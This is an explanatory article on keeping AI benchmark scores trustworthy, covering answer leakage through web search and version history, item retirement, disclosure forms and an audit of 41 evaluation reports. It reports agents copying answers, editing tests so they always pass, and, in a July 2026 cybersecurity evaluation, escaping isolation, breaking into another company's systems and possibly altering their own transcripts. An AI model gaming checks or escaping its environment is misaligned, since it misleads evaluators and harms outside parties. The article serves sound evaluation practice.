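An agent may find the answers during the test. Han and colleagues gave agents web search and tested them on three benchmarks, Humanity's Last Exam, SimpleQA and GPQA. For about 3% of the questions, the agents found the data set with its answers on Hugging Face, a site that hosts models and data sets. When the researchers blocked the site, accuracy on those questions fell by about 15%.

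A fall of 15 percentage points on 3% of the questions lowers the overall score by less than half a point, but that can still matter when the top models are close together. Han and colleagues' further experiments suggest that Hugging Face may not be the only source of answers, so blocking one site isn't enough. Web search is also a problem for private items, because an agent that types a question into a search engine discloses it to the company that runs the engine.

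Solutions to coding tasks can leak even without internet access. Evaluators often take a task from a real bug fix and give the agent the project as it was before the fix. If the copy includes later version history, the agent can look up the solution there. Angulo and colleagues cite a study in which hiding later changes reduced measured performance. The team should remove that history, along with any solutions left in configuration files or by earlier runs.

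Angulo and colleagues also cite a 2025 NIST page on cheating in agent evaluations, which distinguishes finding the answer, such as by copying a bug fix, from exploiting the grader, such as by editing the tests so that they always pass. Isolation helps against copying, and the team can prevent test editing by keeping the tests where the agent can't change them.

Telling the model not to look for answers works only if the model complies, so the team should also read the transcripts, including the commands and web addresses the agent used. It can put recognisable markers in the answer key, which would show up if an agent copied from it. In July 2026, agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation escaped their isolated environment and broke into another company's systems. An agent capable of that may be able to alter its own transcript, so the team also needs to monitor the network from outside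 the environment.

### When to replace items

The team should remove an item as soon as it finds the answer online or discovers an error it can't correct. Items that every current model solves can stay for a while, because they help link old and new versions of the set. Items sent to a developer's service can still be used to test other developers' models unless there is evidence of a wider leak.

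The team has to decide on these rules before it sees the new model's answers. Suppose the model solves 280 of 400 items and the team retires 40 because the model solved them suspiciously quickly. The score falls from 70% to 66.7%, even if none of the 40 had leaked. Choosing which items to retire this way is the same mistake as filtering with the system under test. If the team only suspects a leak, it should report the score both with and without the suspect items.

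Repeated use is a reason to replace a set even when no item is known to have leaked. The team could score up to three variants from each developer on one set and then draw a fresh set from its reserve. Before switching, it should run several reference models on both sets so it can correct for any difference in difficulty. Once it has permanently retired the old items, it can publish them with the full response table so outsiders can check the answer keys.

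The replacement needs as much checking as the original. In February 2026, OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro to replace SWE-bench Verified. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew that recommendation five months later, after an audit found that about 30% of Pro's public tasks were broken. Ganhotra criticises OpenAI for not publishing which tasks it judged faulty in either suite. Without those labels, other people can't recalculate old scores using only the sound tasks.

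### What to publish with a score

A reader needs to know how the team built the set and how it ran the model. For the team's 400 items, the record might look like this:

| Field | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Result | 71% of 400 private items, with a margin of 4.4 points |
| Reference class | 12 named models with versions and settings; 9 used to select items and 3 held back |
| Exclusions | The new model had no part in writing, selecting or marking items; its developer's two earlier releases were used only for calibration |
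| Contamination checks | No copies found in the training data the developer searched; paraphrases not checked; training cutoff unknown |
| Test environment | No internet access; all transcripts read; outside network monitoring in place |
| Elicitation effort | Prompt, tools, software version and limit on time or tokens |
| Attempts | One per item |
| Variants and earlier use | Two variants of this model scored, both reported; nine scores reported on this set so far |

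Elicitation is an evaluator's work to get a model to perform as well as it can, for example by improving the prompt or providing tools. A low score after little elicitation is weak evidence that the model can't do the task. Angulo and colleagues recommend that teams say so if the score was still rising at the highest budget they tried, because the result is then a lower bound.

The number of attempts can greatly change a score. A model that has a 50% chance of solving each item scores 50% with one attempt per item, but about 94% if one success in four attempts is enough. A model that always solves the same half of the items scores 50% either way. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of work on ARC puzzles, found that papers reported the best of several attempts inconsistently, often with different numbers of attempts. Only 13 of 66 papers gave both public and private scores.

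Some developers disclose how they used a test. *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (2026) states that its puzzle-solving system was tuned on the 120 public evaluation tasks. The system scored 76.11% on those tasks and 72.9% on the semi-private set, and the paper concludes that overfitting was limited. But with 120 tasks in each set, the 95% margin on that 3-point gap is about 11 points, so the scores are compatible with no overfitting or with quite a lot. Readers can see this only because the paper reports both scores.

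Scores on developers' internal benchmarks are harder to interpret. Ganhotra cites OpenAI's GPT-5.5 announcement, which reports 73.1% on an internal coding benchmark without explaining what the benchmark contains or how it was checked. He proposes that every score come with an audit trail covering manual reviews, requirements that the tests check but the tasks don't state, and checks for leaks. If part of a benchmark is cleaner than the rest, he would also report a separate score for that part.

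Angulo and colleagues provide a form for some of this information. It has fields for results by subgroup, elicitation, contamination and whether others can generate new items. For each of their five contamination types, the evaluator enters "controlled", "not controlled", "unknown" or "not applicable". The evaluator should explain an "unknown" by stating whether nobody could check, nobody did check, or the information is confidential. Readers can then tell whether further work could settle the question. The form has no field for the reference class, so the team would have to add one.

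### An audit of 41 documents

In their August 2026 audit, Angulo and colleagues had two outside coders apply the form's categories to 41 documents, including system cards (developers' reports on their models), benchmark papers and third-party evaluations. The coders looked only at the first capability score in each document. Three documents were excluded, so the rates at which evaluators disclosed each kind of information are based on the other 38.

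| Information | Fully reported | At least mentioned |
|---|---|---|
| Results by subgroup | 39% | 58% |
| Elicitation | 13% | 92% |
| Whether others can generate new items | 11% | 50% |
| Checks for direct contamination | 5% | 21% |

No document addressed all five types of contamination. The 13% for elicitation counts only documents that described it fully, and nearly all of them said something about it. Angulo and colleagues had predicted that system cards would describe elicitation more often than benchmark papers, but none of the 12 system cards described it fully, compared with 21% of the papers. They point out that a system card covers dozens of evaluations in limited space.

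The two coders often disagreed. Angulo and colleagues measured agreement with kappa, which is 0 when coders agree no more often than chance and 1 when they agree perfectly. Across the eight categories, kappa ranged from 0.00 to 0.35, with a median of 0.21. When one coder coded some documents a second time, kappa between the two rounds was 0.84.

Kappa makes agreement look worse than it was for some categories. For derivative contamination it was 0.00, although the coders agreed on 79% of documents. Almost every entry was "absent", so two coders assigning labels at random, at the same rates as these coders, would have agreed about as often. Agreement was a more serious problem for results by subgroup, where the coders agreed on only 45% of documents. One of the paper's authors settled the disputes, and the 39% in the table could have been as low as 14% or as high as 51% if every dispute had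 been settled the same way.

The percentages are therefore rough, but the lack of full contamination reporting is clear. Evaluators will probably find the form easier to complete for their own tests than the coders did for other people's, because they know which software and settings they used. Readers can't verify an entry such as "controlled" from the form alone, so the team should attach evidence where it can, such as the overlap search settings and the network logs, after removing any text that would reveal the private items.
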